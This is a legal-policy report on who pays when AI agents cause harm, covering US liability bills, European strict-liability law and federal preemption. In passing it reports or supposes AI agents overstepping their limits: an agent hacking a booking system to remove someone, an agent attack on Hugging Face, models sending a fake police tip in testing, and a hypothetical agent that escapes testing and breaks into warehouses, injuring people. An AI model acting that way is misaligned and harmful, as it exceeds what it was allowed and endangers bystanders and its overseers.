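| **Status** | Introduced September 2025 | Discussion draft, March 2026 | Discussion draft, October 2026 | Announced September 2026 |

Sources disagree about whether the last bill has been introduced or only announced. On October 1, Roll Call described it as upcoming, while Graham (2026), in *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say*, reported that the senators had introduced it.

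### The administration's preference for existing law

The Trump administration prefers lawsuits under existing law to new safety rules. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told Congress in September 2026 that the best guarantee of safety is that "the creators are liable for what they build and generate". David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, also argues that existing liability law would work better than new rules, as Eastland (2026) reports in *Trump’s AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue*.

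The law Bessent wants to rely on mostly requires proof of carelessness or a defect, although his sentence sounds like strict liability. The administration's framework from the spring was narrower still. As The Fulcrum describes it, developers should not be responsible when a third party misuses their tools, and Congress should avoid open-ended liability. The AI LEAD Act covers foreseeable misuse, so it conflicts with the first position.

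There is a reasonable case for relying on existing law, which applies now, while any of the four proposals could take years to pass. Ryan Clarkson, whose firm has sued several AI companies, told Axios that consumer-protection and product liability law can do much of what is needed. Calo doubts that courts will impose strict liability, but he expects negligence law to lead developers to improve their testing, as it has in computer security.

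Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown, told senators at the September hearing that state tort law is flexible enough to provide some accountability for AI, but he urged Congress to adopt strict liability for developers. He said the reports on the Hugging Face attack would read like a criminal indictment if "AI agent" were replaced with "OpenAI employee".

Other experts doubt that existing law settles who should pay. Eastland writes that few precedents establish how careful developers must be or who owes damages for a rogue agent. Ben Hayum of the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, told her that the law is unsettled on whether users share responsibility for what they instruct a model to do. In Australia, for example, a man asked his agent to get him into a full fitness class, and it allegedly hacked the booking system and removed somebody else. The developer could blame the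 man's instruction, and he could reply that he never asked for a hack.

Federal officials have also made demands that go beyond the lawsuits they praise. On October 9, the White House's AI task force, the Super Intelligence Force, told companies to disclose incidents immediately and repair any harm, and threatened unspecified consequences. The statement followed news that Anthropic's models had sent a fake tip to the police during testing. The statement cannot create a right to compensation, so a victim would still have to go to court if a developer refused to pay.

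### After the November elections

Democrats won both houses of Congress in November 2026 and will take control in January 2027. These bills will expire when the current Congress ends, so sponsors must reintroduce them in the new one. The AI LEAD Act will also need a new Democratic sponsor in the Senate, because Durbin did not run for reelection.

The CLAIM Act's prospects have probably improved the most. Trahan's party will now control the House Energy and Commerce Committee, on which she sits, and the committee could hold hearings on her draft. The top Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, who would normally become its chair, released her own plan for catastrophic AI risks on the same day, according to Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms*. Hawley will lose the chairmanship of the subcommittee that held the September hearing, though he can still sponsor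 bills from the minority.

A liability law will need more than control of Congress, because most bills need 60 votes to get past a Senate filibuster and Trump can veto whatever passes. Hawley's two bills already have bipartisan support and mostly require proof of fault or a defect. That makes them easier to reconcile with the administration's position than the CLAIM Act, which would hold even careful developers liable.

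## Strict liability in European codes and proposals for AI

Congress has not decided whether AI developers should pay for harm they took reasonable care to avoid. The European Union has debated a similar question since 2020 and has so far settled for product liability. Each member country also has its own tort law, usually in a civil code. German law leaves judges almost no room to create new strict liability, while the French and Italian codes leave them a good deal.

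### The airship at Echterdingen

On August 5, 1908, engine failure forced one of Count Zeppelin's airships down in a field near Echterdingen, in southern Germany. Soldiers kept back a crowd of thousands while forty men held the anchor rope and front cabin and thirty more steadied the rear. That afternoon, a sudden storm tore the airship loose and dragged it about 1,200 meters before it exploded. The anchor chain struck a spectator, who sued.

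The plaintiff lost in three courts, the last of which was the Reichsgericht, then Germany's highest civil court (*RGZ 78, 171*, 1912). Statutes already imposed strict liability for railways, cars and animals, but the court refused to apply them to aviation, "given their exceptional character". It also rejected the argument that flying was so dangerous that going up at all was a fault. It held that the airship's owner had to take exceptional care, and found that he had.

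The judges accepted that such flights would always endanger outsiders, however careful the crew was. In an American court, that finding would largely satisfy the third factor of section 520. But it did not help the spectator, because no German strict liability statute covered airships.

The legislature filled the gap ten years later, in August 1922. Under the air traffic statute, the *Luftverkehrsgesetz* (1922), an aircraft's keeper must pay for accidents without proof of fault. Germany's Federal Court of Justice described this as the strictest liability of its kind in German law, in a decision reproduced by Omnilex (2016). The keeper is liable even when a storm causes the accident, so the spectator would probably win today.

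German legislators have continued to add dangers to strict liability one at a time. In the 1970s, a bill in the Bundestag proposed extending it from electricity and household gas lines to other pipelines. The Environmental Liability Act of 1990 covers pollution from a list of industrial facilities. It also applies to a plant still under construction if the accident comes from the hazard the finished plant would pose. A similar clause in an AI statute could cover models that a developer is still testing.

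This method tends to be slow. Herbert Zech, a law professor, observes in *Gefährdungshaftung und neue Technologien* that the risks of new technologies are hard to predict because the technologies are new. A legislature that must name each danger will often do so only after someone is hurt.

No German statute appears to name frontier AI, so the neighbor in the ammonia case would have to prove that the developer was at fault or that its agent was defective. She might have a stronger claim against the warehouse, which could be strictly liable for the escaping gas if the list in the 1990 act included its refrigeration plant.

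### France and Italy

France's Civil Code of 1804, in a sentence now in Article 1242, makes people liable for damage done by things in their custody. For most of the nineteenth century, lawyers read that sentence as an introduction to the specific rules on animals and collapsing buildings that follow it. In 1896, France's highest civil court used it to hold a tugboat's owner liable for the death of a mechanic in a boiler explosion. In 1930, after a truck had injured a girl, the court held that a custodian must prove an outside cause to escape liability, even if he can prove that he was careful. One such cause is force majeure, an event that nobody could have foreseen or prevented.

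F. H. Lawson and Basil Markesinis write in notes to the English translation of the Reichsgericht decision that French judges developed an "unpromising provision" so skillfully that one might say they perverted it. They add that France also has special statutes for some dangers.

The plaintiff in a French AI case would have to show who had custody of the agent, meaning its use, direction and control. In 1941, French judges held that a doctor no longer had custody of his car after a thief took it. The developer in the ammonia case would similarly argue that custody had passed to the software firm. But when an oxygen cylinder exploded in the 1950s, the court accepted that a supplier might keep custody of a thing's internal structure after handing it over. That reasoning suits an AI model, which a customer can direct but usually cannot inspect. It is also unsettled whether software counts as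 a "thing".

Article 2050 of Italy's 1942 code is closer to section 520. Anyone who causes harm through an activity that is dangerous by nature or because of the means used must pay compensation unless he proves that he took every suitable measure to prevent the harm. Judges decide which activities qualify, and they have included supplying gas cylinders and making blood products. In 2009, Italy's highest court accepted that making and selling cigarettes also qualifies, although defendants can still argue that the smokers suing them knew the risk. The Seventh Circuit had feared this kind of extension in the handgun cases. For some years, an Italian statute also applied Article 2050 to the processing of personal data, so the activity does not have to be physical.

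As written, Article 2050 is not quite strict liability, because a defendant who proves enough care owes nothing. But Italian judges demand so much proof that the result is often similar. The developer in the ammonia case would have a better chance than most defendants because it tested for months, but it would bear the burden of proof, not the neighbor.

### How much depends on the code

German law leaves it to the legislature to decide whether AI developers should be strictly liable, so a German judge's refusal to impose such liability is weak evidence of how dangerous the judge thinks AI is. American judges are freer, because section 520 is about as open as Article 2050. If a state's highest court refuses to extend strict liability to frontier AI, it must have other reasons, such as Posner's preference for negligence or Lord Goff's view in the tannery case that legislators should decide.

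But the written law explains only part of the difference. Austria, like Germany, imposes strict liability through statutes for particular dangers. Some of those statutes came from Germany, including the air traffic law that an appeals court discussed in a helicopter case on JUSLINE. Yet Austrian judges extend such statutes by analogy to other equally dangerous enterprises. An Austrian court could therefore extend the rules for railways and aircraft to AI agents, which a German court would not do. French judges barely used their code's sentence on custody for ninety years, then began to rely on it although its wording had not changed.

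Legislators in a country with cautious judges can still use the German method. The Future of Life Institute's model state bill does this by declaring frontier development abnormally dangerous.

### The European Parliament's draft of 2020

The European Commission proposes EU laws. The European Parliament and the Council, which represents the member governments, then amend and adopt them. The Parliament cannot propose a law, but it can ask the Commission to propose one. It did so for AI liability on October 20, 2020, voting 626 to 25, with 40 abstentions, for a resolution with a complete draft law attached.

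The European Parliament's *Civil liability regime for artificial intelligence* (2020) would have made operators of "high-risk" AI systems strictly liable. An annex would list those systems, and the Commission would review the list at least every six months. The only general defense would be force majeure, so an operator could not avoid liability by proving that it had been careful or that the system had acted autonomously.

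Operators of unlisted systems would be liable only if they were at fault, but the court would presume fault unless the operator proved that it had chosen, monitored and updated the system carefully. If a hacker interfered with the system and could not be found or pay, the operator would have to pay instead. The resolution also suggested strict liability for unlisted systems that repeatedly caused serious harm. That could have mattered for AI agents, which barely existed in 2020 and might not have been listed in time.

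The draft distinguished two kinds of operator. The "frontend operator" controls a risk from the system and benefits from using it, as a car's owner does. The "backend operator" continuously shapes the technology and provides data and essential support. In the ammonia case, the software firm would be the frontend operator. The developer would resemble a backend operator, but the draft excluded backend operators whom product liability law already covered. If the agent had been on the list, the neighbor could have collected from the firm without proving fault, but she might have had to prove a defect to collect from the developer.

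The result would be different if the agent escaped during the developer's own tests. The developer would then be the only operator, and the draft's rules took priority over product liability when the only operator was also the producer.

The draft made insurance compulsory, as it is for cars, and capped compensation at €2 million for death or injury and €1 million for property damage and some economic loss. These caps were low because everyone harmed by the same operation of the same system had to share them. In the earlier $5 billion accident, 120 people died after an agent broke into 200 warehouses. If a court treated the break-ins as one operation, the families would receive less than €17,000 per death, and less still if others were injured. If it treated each break-in as a separate operation, the total cap for deaths and injuries could rise to €400 million.

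The drafters seem to have been confused about the liability cap. In the preamble, they justified its low level by saying that the regulation dealt with harm to a single person, but the operative text divided one cap among everyone harmed. They encouraged member states to create temporary compensation funds for larger disasters and rejected an EU-wide publicly funded scheme.

### The AI Liability Directive

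In September 2022, the Commission departed from the Parliament's approach and proposed an AI Liability Directive that would have kept fault as the basis of liability but made it easier to prove. According to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission officially withdrew proposal for a Directive on adapting non-contractual civil* (2025), the directive would have let courts request evidence from AI providers and, under certain conditions, presume causation. The neighbor would have gained access to the developer's test records. But if those records showed that the developer had been careful, the presumption of causation would not have helped her, because there would have been no fault to connect to her injury.

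Agence Europe's *AI liability directive should be extended and include strict liability* reported in September 2024 that the European Parliament's research service had recommended extending the directive to cover general-purpose AI.

On February 11, 2025, the European Commission announced that it planned to withdraw the proposed AI Liability Directive because it saw "no foreseeable agreement". IAPP's *European Commission withdraws AI Liability Directive from consideration* notes that the technology industry had been pushing for simpler rules. The announcement also followed a Paris summit at which U.S. Vice President JD Vance had criticized European AI regulation, but Verfassungsblog's *Anatomy of a Fall* (2025) says the proposal was already in trouble before then. Maastricht University's *The Withdrawal of the AI Liability Directive* agrees that it was "always on shaky ground".

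Axel Voss, the German member who led the Parliament's work on the proposal, called the withdrawal a "strategic mistake", according to Newswav's *EU Commission to decide whether to scrap AI liability rules by August*. Henna Virkkunen, the technology commissioner, argued that the directive would have led to different rules in different countries, according to IPWatchdog's *EU Commission Confirms that SEP Regulation, AI Liability Directive are Officially Scrapped* (2025). She had a point, because the proposal depended on each country's own law of fault, though those laws differ without the directive too. The European Parliament's *AI liability directive* page records the formal withdrawal in October 2025.

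### Software as a product from December 9, 2026

The EU adopted a revised Product Liability Directive in 2024. A directive tells member countries what their law must achieve, and each country writes its own statute. This one applies to products that companies place on the market or put into service after December 9, 2026, according to the European Parliament's *Liability for defective products*. Older products stay under the 1985 rules. But if an update or a model's continuous learning substantially changes a product, it counts as new under the new directive from the date of the change.

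The European Parliament and Council's *Directive on liability for defective products and repealing Council Directive 85/374/EEC* (2024) treats software as a product, whether it runs on a customer's device or in the cloud. That question is still open in the United States. Under the directive, an AI developer counts as the software's manufacturer. If the developer is outside the EU, a victim can also sue the software's importer or the developer's authorized representative.

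Under the directive, only individuals can claim compensation for death, injury, medically recognized psychological harm, and damage to property or data. The directive excludes property used only for work and data used for professional purposes, and it covers lost income only if the loss results from a covered harm. Under such a rule, the neighbor could claim for her burned lungs, but the warehouse could not claim for its computers, and Hugging Face could not claim for the attack on its servers.

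Free and open-source software is exempt unless it is developed or supplied commercially. A hobbyist who gives away a model would not be liable, but a company that builds the model into a commercial product would be liable for its defects. It is less clear how courts will treat a large developer that gives away a model's weights while selling other services, because software can be supplied commercially even when it is free.

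### Why the neighbor must still prove a defect

Under the EU's product liability directive, a product is defective if it does not provide the safety that the public is entitled to expect or that the law requires. The injured person must prove the defect, the damage, and the causal link between them. EU lawmakers considered it fair for the manufacturer to pay even if it was careful, but only if its product was defective. A model that meets the directive's safety standard therefore creates no liability under it, even if the model injures someone.

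Courts must presume that a product was defective in several situations, unless the manufacturer proves otherwise:

- The manufacturer fails to disclose relevant evidence that the court has ordered it to produce.
- The product breaks a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent that kind of harm.
- An obvious malfunction during ordinary or foreseeable use caused the damage.
- Technical complexity makes the defect excessively difficult to prove, and the victim shows that a defect is likely.

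These presumptions would help the neighbor a great deal. A database tool that breaks into a warehouse has arguably malfunctioned in an obvious way, and she would not have to explain how the model works. The preamble also states that a manufacturer that designs a product capable of developing unexpected behavior should remain liable for harm that behavior causes. The developer could not reduce what it owed her by blaming the software firm or the warehouse, because a third party's conduct does not reduce liability for a defective product.

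The developer's best answer would be the "development risk" defense. A manufacturer is not liable if it proves that nobody could have discovered the defect, given the most advanced scientific and technical knowledge available. A developer that had used the best known tests and never seen such behavior would have a plausible case. The defense weakens as researchers learn more. If the developer can still update the agent, it must take account of what researchers discover after the release.

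Member countries may remove this defense for specific categories of products if they can justify doing so in the public interest. A country could therefore make frontier developers liable for defects that nobody could have found, but victims would still have to prove the defects existed.

The directive would help much less if the agent had escaped from an internal test. A manufacturer is not liable if it proves that it did not place the product on the market or put it into service, and a test in California would not normally count as either.

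Unlike the Parliament's 2020 draft, the directive does not allow countries to cap a manufacturer's liability. It does not require insurance either.

### Bertolini's case for strict liability

The Parliament's legal affairs committee commissioned a study of what to do about the proposed AI Liability Directive while the Commission was preparing to withdraw it. In the study, *Artificial Intelligence and Civil Liability*, Bertolini (2025) ranked four options. He recommended strict liability for high-risk AI and considered a new fault-based rule for the same systems an acceptable compromise. He rejected withdrawal, but thought that adopting the proposal unchanged would be even worse, because a weak directive would stand in the way of a better one.

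Bertolini wants victims to be compensated without long lawsuits. He sees no evidence that product liability has made manufacturers invest more in safety, and thinks safety regulation and concern for reputation work better. American supporters of strict liability, such as Weil, base their case much more on its power to change developers' behavior.

Bertolini's most distinctive idea is a single defendant, whom the victim can sue without working out what went wrong. He imagines a man with bionic arms who dies when his car leaves the road. The man may have made a driving mistake, the arms may have misread his nerve signals, or a technician may have serviced them badly. Bertolini argues that making all the companies jointly and severally liable would not solve this problem, because some of them may have had nothing to do with the accident. If each had to insure against every accident anyway, they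 would all pay for the same coverage. He would instead make one company pay and let it recover the money from whoever was at fault.

He would also drop the Parliament's caps. A €2 million limit is higher than necessary for a smart-home gadget and far too low for a driverless car that injures several people. He would allow only force majeure as a defense, perhaps with an exception for a totally reckless victim.

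The study is less clear about who the single defendant should be. Bertolini first describes it as the operator that controls the system and profits from it. To fit the AI Act, the safety law the EU adopted in 2024, he then prefers to cover both the provider, which puts the system on the market, and the deployer, which uses it professionally. He thinks it will be easy to tell which of them the victim was dealing with, but the neighbor in the ammonia case was dealing with neither. Since the software firm was using the agent, she would probably have to sue the firm, and the developer would pay only if the firm sued it in turn. If the firm went bankrupt first, she might recover little. Bertolini mentions that joint and several liability could give victims more protection, although he has just argued against relying on it.

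The category of "high-risk" AI is a more basic problem. Bertolini himself notes that the AI Act does not define it by measuring danger, and that two similar industrial robots can be classified differently. Providers can also argue that their own systems are not high-risk, so he wants an official procedure to certify in advance whether a system is. He would prefer separate rules for different uses, such as medicine and driving. The category fits frontier AI especially poorly because the AI Act mostly identifies high-risk systems by their intended use and regulates general-purpose models separately. An agent that a firm uses to speed up a database would not normally qualify, however capable it was.

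Bertolini also acknowledges that Gerhard Wagner, a German tort law expert, disagrees with him about whether an operator rule would be clear and simple to apply. Nobody seems to have published a full reply to the study.

As of early December 2026, the Commission does not appear to have proposed a replacement for the AI Liability Directive. Member countries can still act on their own. The Product Liability Directive limits how strict their rules on defective products can be, but it allows national claims based on something other than a defect. French and Italian judges could therefore continue to develop Articles 1242 and 2050, and the German legislature could add AI agents to its list of dangers.

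## How federal law could override state claims against AI developers

Because the Constitution makes valid federal law supreme over state law, Congress can preempt (displace) state liability rules for AI. It can also let states make their own, as the EU partly does with its members. Congress has not yet passed a preemption statute for AI, but several 2026 drafts contain preemption clauses. Some would probably block a state statute imposing strict liability on AI developers but leave courts free to impose it.

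### Three kinds of preemption

Express preemption occurs when Congress specifies in a statute which state laws are displaced. Field preemption occurs when federal regulation of a subject is so thorough that it leaves no room for state law. Conflict preemption occurs when a company cannot obey both state and federal law, or when the state law obstructs Congress's goals. Field and conflict preemption can apply even if the federal statute never mentions state law.

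Nuclear safety is a standard example of a field reserved for federal regulation, yet tort claims survived in it. In 1974, plutonium contaminated the body and apartment of Karen Silkwood, a laboratory analyst at a Kerr-McGee plant in Oklahoma. She died in a car crash about a week later, and her father sued the company over the contamination. The trial judge let the jury consider strict liability as well as negligence, and the jury awarded $505,000 in compensation and $10 million in punitive damages.

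In *Silkwood v. Kerr-McGee* (1984), the U.S. Supreme Court held by five votes to four that federal control of nuclear safety did not preempt a state-law award of punitive damages against Kerr-McGee. Oklahoma could not regulate the plant's safety, but the Court found that when Congress passed the Price-Anderson Act, it expected injured people to keep suing under state law. Kerr-McGee also argued that such awards would frustrate the federal policy of promoting nuclear power, but the Court answered that Congress had not put that goal above all others. An AI developer could expect a similar answer if it argued that strict liability would frustrate a federal policy of leading the world in AI.

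### When a jury verdict counts as a "requirement"

Many federal statutes forbid states to impose "requirements" of their own. A verdict for damages can function as a requirement, even though the company can pay and carry on as before. A jury that finds a warning inadequate has in effect found that state law required a better one, and the threat of more verdicts can change a company's behavior as much as a regulation can.

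*Cipollone v. Liggett Group* (1992), a suit over a smoker's fatal lung cancer, addressed whether federal cigarette law blocked state damages claims. A 1965 statute had barred states from requiring any "statement" about smoking and health in cigarette advertising, and the Supreme Court held that this wording did not cover damages claims. In 1969 Congress changed it to bar any "requirement or prohibition" on advertising or promotion, and most of the justices agreed that the new wording did cover them. It blocked much of the family's failure-to-warn claim for the years after the change, but not the claim that the company had broken its promises.

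*Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008) arose after a balloon catheter burst while a doctor was opening Charles Riegel's blocked artery. The Food and Drug Administration had approved the catheter after a detailed review, and a federal statute barred state requirements for medical devices that were "different from, or in addition to" the federal ones. The Supreme Court held that this statute preempted Riegel's negligence and strict product liability claims. The statute did not limit preemption to rules written specially for devices, so the Court rejected Riegel's argument that tort duties were exempt because they apply to every kind of product.

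The most recent case is *Monsanto v. Durnell*, which the Supreme Court decided 7–2 on June 25, 2026 (Hjelmaas, *SCOTUS Rules FIFRA Preempts State Failure-to-Warn Claims for Roundup Cancer Warnings*). John Durnell blamed the weedkiller Roundup for his cancer, and a Missouri jury awarded him $1.25 million because Monsanto had not warned him. Tennessee Farm Bureau's *Monsanto Co. V. Durnell* (2026) notes that both sides accepted that state tort duties count as labeling requirements. They disagreed about whether the Environmental Protection Agency's decision to register Roundup without asking for a cancer warning was a federal requirement. The Court held that it was, and that it "cannot be altered by state law, including state tort suits" (Faegre Drinker's *Supreme Court Decides Monsanto v. Durnell*). The Court reversed the Missouri judgment and sent the case back.

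The law firm Dechert reads the opinion as applying to similar statutes on over-the-counter drugs, cosmetics and some foods. The opinion could also matter for AI if Congress had a federal agency approve frontier models and barred states from adding "requirements". The agency's approval of a model could then end many tort claims over it, including claims about dangers the agency had considered and decided to tolerate.

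The neighbor in the ammonia case would have an argument that Riegel and Durnell did not. A blaster who pays for a cracked foundation has not necessarily broken any duty, and strict liability for an abnormally dangerous activity would likewise not require an AI developer to do anything differently. In *Bates v. Dow Agrosciences* (2005), an earlier pesticide case, the Court said that a requirement is a rule a company must obey, not a verdict that merely gives it a reason to change its behavior. The developer would quote *Cipollone* in reply and argue that damages can regulate an industry whatever the legal theory behind them. The neighbor's argument seems sound on the wording of *Bates*, but relying on it would be risky, especially if the damages were large enough to stop companies from training models at all.

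### Federal approval without a preemption clause

Federal approval does much less to protect a company when the statute has no preemption clause. Diana Levine, a Vermont musician, lost her forearm to gangrene after a clinic injected an anti-nausea drug by a risky method. Federal regulators had approved the drug's label, but Congress had never written a preemption clause for prescription drugs. In *Wyeth v. Levine* (2009), the Court let her verdict against the manufacturer stand. The manufacturer could have obeyed both state and federal law by strengthening its warning, and the Court treated the approved label as a minimum.

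Many statutes also contain a savings clause, which protects some state law from preemption. *Geier v. American Honda* (2000) shows that such a clause may not be enough to protect a state claim. Alexis Geier hit a tree in a 1987 Honda that had no airbag, and she sued the company for leaving it out. The federal auto safety statute provided that obeying a federal standard did not exempt anyone from common-law liability. The Court agreed that this clause saved her claim from the statute's express preemption clause, but it still ruled against her, five to four. Regulators had deliberately let carmakers choose among several safety devices, and a rule requiring airbags would have obstructed that plan.

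Suppose a federal agency similarly let developers choose among several ways of containing AI agents, so that it could learn which worked best. A jury that found a developer negligent for choosing one of them would create the same conflict as in *Geier*. A strict liability verdict might not, since the developer would pay for the harm whichever method it chose. Federal law could therefore preempt some negligence claims without preempting strict liability claims for the same harm.

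### What the 2025 executive order can do

President Trump signed an executive order against state AI laws on December 11, 2025. He directed the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge those laws in court and the Commerce Department to list the most burdensome ones. He also directed agencies to look for ways to withhold federal money, including some broadband funds, from states that have such laws, and White House advisers to draft a preemption bill for Congress.

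The order cannot preempt state law by itself, because it binds federal officials, not state judges. Super Lawyers' *State vs. Federal AI Regulation* points out that the administration also cannot rely on a new federal AI law, because Congress hasn't passed one. The task force therefore has to argue that a state law violates the Constitution or an existing federal statute. An ordinary tort rule, which treats in-state and out-of-state developers alike, would be hard to attack on either ground.

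A federal agency can preempt state law by regulation, but only within the powers Congress has given it. The order asked the Federal Communications Commission to consider a national disclosure standard for AI models that would preempt conflicting state laws. *Here's the draft Trump executive order on AI* describes a leaked version that already included this idea. Congress created the commission to regulate communications, so its authority over AI models is doubtful. Even a valid disclosure standard would not determine who pays for an injury.

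The order threatens statutes more than court rulings. A legislature considering a strict liability bill might drop it to protect the state's broadband money, while judges hearing an injury case aren't responsible for the state's budget. The Justice Department could also sue a state attorney general who sought penalties under a statute like the ARCH Act. In a private tort suit, it could do little more than file a brief supporting the developer.

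### The 2025 moratorium

Only Congress can preempt state AI law broadly, and it came close to trying in 2025. A clause in the House's budget bill, quoted in Hung (2026), would have stopped states for ten years from enforcing "any law or regulation regulating artificial intelligence models" or AI systems. R Street Institute's *Understanding the Proposed AI Moratorium* (2025) described the clause as covering laws that specifically target AI, but the clause did not include the word "specifically".

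The bill exempted generally applicable laws and explicitly mentioned civil liability in that exemption. A state could enforce such a law against an AI system only if the law treated other systems with comparable functions the same way. Negligence law would normally pass that test because careless makers of ordinary software can also be liable, but a strict liability rule for AI alone would fail it. The Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*.

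### The Great American AI Act

On June 4, 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan released a 269-page discussion draft of the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act. Obernolte had supported the moratorium. According to Bullock's *Congress Should Do Something* (2026), Trahan, who later drafted the CLAIM Act, accepted preemption in exchange for federal safety rules. Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026) described the draft as freezing state AI laws for three years, but the draft is narrower than that.

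Under section 121, no state could "establish, continue in effect, or enforce" any law or regulation "specifically regulating the development" of an AI model. The *Section-by-Section Summary* from Congresswoman Lori Trahan's office paraphrases "specifically regulating" as "specifically targeting". Development means what a developer does with a model before deploying it, including training, fine-tuning, and deciding whether it is safe enough to deploy.

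According to McGuireWoods' *The Great American AI Act* (2026), the draft's savings clause says the law would not preempt laws of general applicability or state laws on what happens after a company deploys a model, and would not "abridge or alter" common-law remedies. Trahan's office confirms in *Frequently Asked Questions* (2026) that these remedies include product liability claims.

It is unclear exactly which statutes the clause would reach. Some commentators think it covers only the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois. Bullock, a lawyer at the research group LawAI, doubts that a court would read it so narrowly. The sponsors' own list supports his doubt, because it includes a California law on summaries of training data and part of another on watermarks. Bullock also says, however, that the phrase "specifically regulating" is relatively narrow and appears in no existing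 preemption statute. The Future of Privacy Forum adds that many state laws do not separate development from deployment. A law about how companies offer chatbots would probably survive, but one that required them to retrain a model before release might not.

The ARCH Act, the Future of Life Institute's model state bill, would have the same problem. Section 121 could bar its declaration that developing and training frontier models is abnormally dangerous, but perhaps not its declaration that releasing them is, since release is arguably deployment. Victims might also argue that the act creates a common-law remedy because it describes its rule as part of the state's common law. A judge would probably reject this argument because the legislature would have written the rule.

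Rhode Island's H 8052 would be safer from federal override because it makes a developer liable for what an AI system does, usually in a customer's hands, and does not single out how the company trained it. But both bills would be most vulnerable in a case like the Hugging Face attack, because the federal draft treats evaluating a model before deployment as part of developing it.

The three-year limit also leaves unclear whether someone injured while the clause is in force could sue under the state law after it expires. Suppose Congress enacted the clause on July 1, 2027, and an agent injured the neighbor in 2028 in a state that had passed the ARCH Act. She could bring her common-law claims immediately. She could also wait until the clause expired in July 2030 and then sue under the ARCH Act, which allows six years to bring a claim. The developer would argue that the state law had no force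 on the day of the accident. The words "continue in effect" favor the developer, because they suggest that Congress would suspend the law itself and not just its enforcement.

The draft has since become a narrower bill, the FRONTIER Act. Baeza Garcia (2026), in *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*, describes it as a stand-alone measure drawn from the draft, with audits and transparency reports for frontier developers. Obernolte introduced it on July 23 as H.R. 9925, with Trahan among its five original cosponsors, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). Like the bills on liability, it will expire with the current Congress in January.

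### The Senate and Anthropic drafts

The Senate draft reported in September 2026 would impose a federal duty of care on developers and override state AI laws. Senators John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar were negotiating it but had published no text when Stan described the talks, so it was not possible to check for a savings clause. Thune and Cruz will be in the minority from January.

The missing clause matters more here than in a bill about disclosure. If only the government could enforce the new duty, and the override covered tort claims, the neighbor would lose her state claims without gaining a federal one. In *Silkwood*, the Court found it hard to believe that Congress would remove all recourse for injured people "without comment". A judge could use the same reasoning to preserve her claims if the final text were vague, but not if it expressly barred them.

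Anthropic had been circulating its own draft bill among congressional offices when Politico published it on October 16. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, writes that the draft mostly resembles the FRONTIER Act on preemption. The draft would displace state laws that govern frontier AI but not others, such as those on child safety. Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal affairs team, wrote that the draft "preserves the role of state common law on liability" and that any ambiguity favors the states. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, reprints that statement and rejects most of it.

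The draft treats damages and court orders differently. Hashim reports that the bill would stop state legislatures and courts from suspending a model because of catastrophic risk. The neighbor could sue for her hospital bills, but she might not be able to get a state court to shut down the agent that injured her, even if it was likely to do the same thing again. Safety advocates objected that the bill would make a dangerous model harder to stop (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*).

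Cimino conceded that the preemption wording was "not precise enough" and promised to revise it, but the changes he described concern standards for evaluators and a lab's ability to shut a model down, not liability. He defended preemption in general by pointing to federal law on nuclear safety and high-risk medical devices. Victims of nuclear accidents can still sue under state law after *Silkwood*, but *Riegel* bars most claims over approved devices. Whether a promise to preserve the common law protects state claims therefore depends on the final wording.

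### Three clauses and three claims

The moratorium covered all state AI law, and the Great American AI Act covers laws aimed at development. The AI LEAD Act, the bipartisan product liability bill from 2025, would displace only state laws that conflict with it and would let states adopt stronger protections. The table applies each kind of clause to three claims the neighbor might bring over a deployed agent.

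| Clause | Negligence | Judge-made strict liability | State AI strict liability statute |
|---|---|---|---|
| **All state AI law, with an exception for general laws** | Probably survives | Doubtful, because the ruling may count as AI law | Barred |
| **Laws aimed at AI development, with common-law remedies saved** | Survives | Probably survives | Barred if it targets training or testing; may survive if it targets deployed models |
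| **Conflicting law only** | Survives unless a verdict would undo a specific federal choice | Survives; a conflict is harder to show | Survives unless it obstructs a federal program |

Which state claims survive depends largely on the savings clauses. If Congress kept the first clause but dropped its exception, negligence claims would be in doubt as well. If it instead barred state "requirements" and had an agency approve models, all three claims could be preempted under *Riegel* and *Durnell*, whether a court or a legislature had made the rule.

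The second row could also change after Congress acted. Under the Great American AI Act, licensed auditors would assess whether a developer's plans achieve "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation", and the Commerce Department could write detailed rules. A developer that had passed its audit might argue, as Honda did, that federal officials had already decided how much risk to accept and that a jury could not override their decision. *Wyeth* is the better comparison as long as the federal rules set only minimum standards. The developer's argument would be stronger if the department said publicly that it had deliberately weighed safety against the speed of development.

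### Would a court ruling survive where a statute would not?

The middle row of the table suggests that strict liability may be harder to preempt if it comes from courts rather than legislatures. Drafters with different aims seem to agree on saving tort law. Trahan's office and Cimino both promise to preserve common-law claims. Ball is wary of making AI policy through tort suits, but his draft statute would also preserve those claims. The draft's findings list common law among the "laws of general applicability" that states should keep.

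A Supreme Court decision about boats supports the same conclusion. Jeanne Sprietsma fell from a motorboat, and its propeller killed her. Her husband sued the engine's maker for not fitting a propeller guard. Under federal law, no state could "establish, continue in effect, or enforce a law or regulation" setting its own boat safety standards. In *Sprietsma v. Mercury Marine* (2002), the Court unanimously held that these words refer to statutes and regulations, not to common-law claims. The draft Great American AI Act uses almost the same phrase, with "any law" instead of "a law". A developer could argue that this difference matters, but the draft also expressly preserves common-law remedies, as the boat statute preserved common-law liability.

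A federal law that preempts state AI laws would arguably also preempt court rulings that single out AI. When a court holds that training frontier models is abnormally dangerous, its decision covers every company that trains them, as a statute would, and imposes a burden that makers of other software do not bear. A developer could reasonably argue that Congress would have no reason to stop state legislatures from making that rule but let state supreme courts make it.

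The victim would answer that the court would only be applying a general rule, section 520 or section 20 of the Restatement, to new facts. That rule covers blasting, fireworks and anything else dangerous enough. If applying a general rule to AI turned it into AI law, then a negligence verdict against a developer would be AI law too, and an exception for general laws would not protect any claim against one.

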